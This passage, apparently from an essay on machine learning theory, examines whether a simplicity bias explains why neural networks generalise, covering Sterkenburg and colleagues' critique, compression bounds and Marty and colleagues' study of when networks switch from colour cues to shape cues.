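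These examples show that a flexible model can predict well. They don't show that a soft preference is enough, because the preference also has to suit the data. If the polynomial's penalty fell most heavily on the low powers, the model would be just as flexible and its preference just as soft, but it would usually predict badly between points on a straight line. Wilson answers this objection by citing Goldblum and colleagues for the claim that real data and neural networks both favour low Kolmogorov complexity. He considers the optimiser's own biases helpful but unnecessary, and cites the guess-and-check results that Peleg and Hein had disputed the year before.

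### What the classical theory proves

Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn argued in August 2026 that explanations of this kind have a gap. Classical theorems show that error estimates are reliable when the class of models is simple. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that case.

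They illustrate the classical result with a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and the shopper considers only rules that draw a straight line across the square and call one side good. This class has low capacity, so after enough mangoes, the share that any line has got wrong is probably close to the share it will get wrong in future. The guarantee holds even if no straight line separates good mangoes from bad ones. In that case, every line does badly on the mangoes already tasted, so the shopper learns that no line predicts well. The theory therefore supports choosing a simple class without assuming that simple rules are true.

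Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile learning theory with the no-free-lunch theorems in the same way. Many standard methods take a class of models as an input, along with the data, and the theory guarantees that they find nearly the best model in that class. The user is responsible for choosing a good class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that the theory's justification is always relative to the chosen class.

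This guarantee doesn't help with networks that can fit any labels, so the newer accounts explain these networks' success by saying that training selects a simple function from all those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation must also assume that simple functions are more likely to be right. In their view, the name "Occam's razor" makes this substantial assumption look like an established principle of method.

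The simplicity of a class of functions is different from the simplicity of its members. Suppose someone writes down 1,000 randomly generated functions of seven bits before seeing any data. Hardly any of them has a description much shorter than its table, but the class is small, so it has the same generalization guarantee as a list of 1,000 very simple functions. The curves sin(α*x*) differ only in the number α, but the class has infinite capacity, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which some value of α produces any chosen pattern of signs.

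### Simple in which language

The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it. A programming language could have a one-letter command for some irregular table of 128 outputs, which would make that table simpler than parity in that language. Anyone who explains good prediction by simplicity must therefore say why simplicity in a particular language matters. For this reason, Sterkenburg and colleagues count the choice of language as part of the bias.

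Wilson replies by citing the invariance theorem, by which the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same data in two universal languages differ by at most a constant, the length of the shortest compiler from one language to the other. Wilson estimates this constant to be at most on the order of kilobytes, which is negligible for a dataset of terabytes.

That reply works only for large datasets. Lotfi and colleagues' best compressed network for MNIST took up 0.38 kilobytes, less than many compilers. Even with a million examples, an extra 10 kilobytes would alone make the compression bound's penalty about 17 percentage points. The theorem also applies only to universal languages, so researchers who define simplicity as smoothness or a small weight norm have no such result. The norm can also differ between two sets of parameters that give the same function.

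### Measuring the match

Compression bounds link the file size of one network to its error, which makes them a candidate for the missing theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such a bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues expect such compressibility because real datasets have a great deal of structure, but that assumption itself needs support. Sterkenburg and colleagues also suggest that Wilson's version of the bound may belong to classical theory, which deals with learners that trade some fit for simplicity.

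Their criticism is right about what the bounds can establish before anyone has looked at the data, but it is less convincing afterwards. Once researchers have a short file that fits the training set, the guarantee requires only that new examples come from the same source. Researchers no longer have to assume that the labels are compressible, because the file demonstrates it. Lotfi and colleagues found no such file for shuffled labels.

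The best reply to the argument, which generalises this point, is that one can measure how well a network's bias suits a dataset without claiming that the world is simple. The marginal likelihood P(U) measures this, and the PAC-Bayes bound converts it into a limit on error.

But the measurement is nearly circular as an explanation of good prediction, since a high P(U) means that a learner using this prior would have predicted most of the training labels well from the earlier ones. The experiments that weakened the bias add independent evidence, because they kept the targets the same and the error on simple ones rose. Together, the measurement and the experiments give good reason to think that networks predict well because their bias matches the data, at least in the small systems that researchers have tested.

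Researchers have not yet explained why the prior matches so many datasets. Calling the prior "simple" doesn't explain it, because a prior can match the data without favouring simple functions.

### Where the match might come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible sources, without endorsing any of them. One is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen, for instance, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and accepts that this principle has no deeper justification. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim about the world hard to believe. If the success of machine learning is used as evidence for the claim, the claim can't also explain that success.

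Another possibility is that people make the data simple. They decide what to record, sort it into categories and standardise it, which may create simple patterns even if nobody intends to. This is plausible for a curated set such as MNIST, in which every digit is centred and roughly the same size. It is less plausible for text collected from the internet, which people wrote for other reasons and model developers use with comparatively little preparation.

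The most modest option is to give up the general claim and study each kind of data separately. Sterkenburg and colleagues point to Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argued in 2025 that deep networks are well suited to exploit special statistical properties of photographs, including correlations among many pixels and patterns that follow power laws. On this view, the bias that works for photographs may not be a bias towards simplicity.

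The experiments favour the local explanation, because the activation functions that Teney and colleagues learned from data helped with tabular data and arithmetic but barely helped with standard images. A local explanation explains less than a general principle would, but researchers can test it by changing the property in question and retraining the network.

### A preference that changes with the amount of data

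Which function a network learns also depends on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when the choice will change. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of a function *p* plus whatever information is still needed to recover the labels from its predictions:

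total bits = L(*p*) + N*h*(*p*)

L(*p*) is the length of the function's description, N the number of examples, and *h*(*p*) the average number of further bits per label. With few examples, L(*p*) dominates and the shortest description uses a simple function, even an inaccurate one. As N grows, accuracy matters more. Setting the two totals equal shows that a more complex function 2 overtakes a simpler function 1 at

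N = (L₂ − L₁)/(*h*₁ − *h*₂)

A common example is a classifier that has to tell water birds from land birds. Most photographs of water birds show water, so the background is an easy but unreliable clue. The bird's shape takes more data to learn, but it also works when the background is misleading, as with a duck in a field.

Marty and colleagues built an artificial version with handwritten digits, where the network had to decide whether a digit was at least 5. In one set-up, the digit's colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time and its shape always did. Under the colour rule, each label still takes 0.81 bits to specify, while a perfect shape rule leaves nothing to specify. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 1,200 examples.

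In another set-up, colour was useless by itself and 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit's shape. A column of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 100 random patterns, which indicated whether red meant "5 or more" or "less than 5" in that image. A network that memorised all the patterns could combine them with the colour and get every label right. The theory predicts that networks will rely first on shape and then, with enough data, on the patterns.

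Marty and colleagues estimated L by training networks on more and more examples in which only one clue was informative, then adding up how much worse the predictions were at each stage than at the end. By this measure, a function is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then trained new networks on images containing all the clues. To test which clue each network relied on, they shuffled each clue in turn among the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy.

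The networks switched from one kind of clue to another close to where the theory predicted, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points across all the settings. They switched to shape earlier when colour was made less reliable, and switched to the patterns later when more patterns were added. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump because each of its candidate functions uses only one kind of clue.

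With little data, the preference for simplicity leads the network to rely on colour, which fails if the colours change. With a moderate amount, the preference helps by keeping the network on shape and away from patterns that would be useless on images from a new source. More data can then make predictions on such images worse.

The correlation is impressive, but it comes from small fully connected networks and a single artificial task. Marty and colleagues measured each clue separately before testing the clues in competition, so the prediction isn't circular. But it relies on a notion of simplicity defined by the learner, so it can't explain why some functions are quick to learn. By this standard, the parity of 40 bits would count as extremely complex for a transformer, even though a short program can compute it. The prediction also doesn't separate smooth functions from short programs, because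 a colour rule is simpler than a list of 100 arbitrary patterns on almost any measure.
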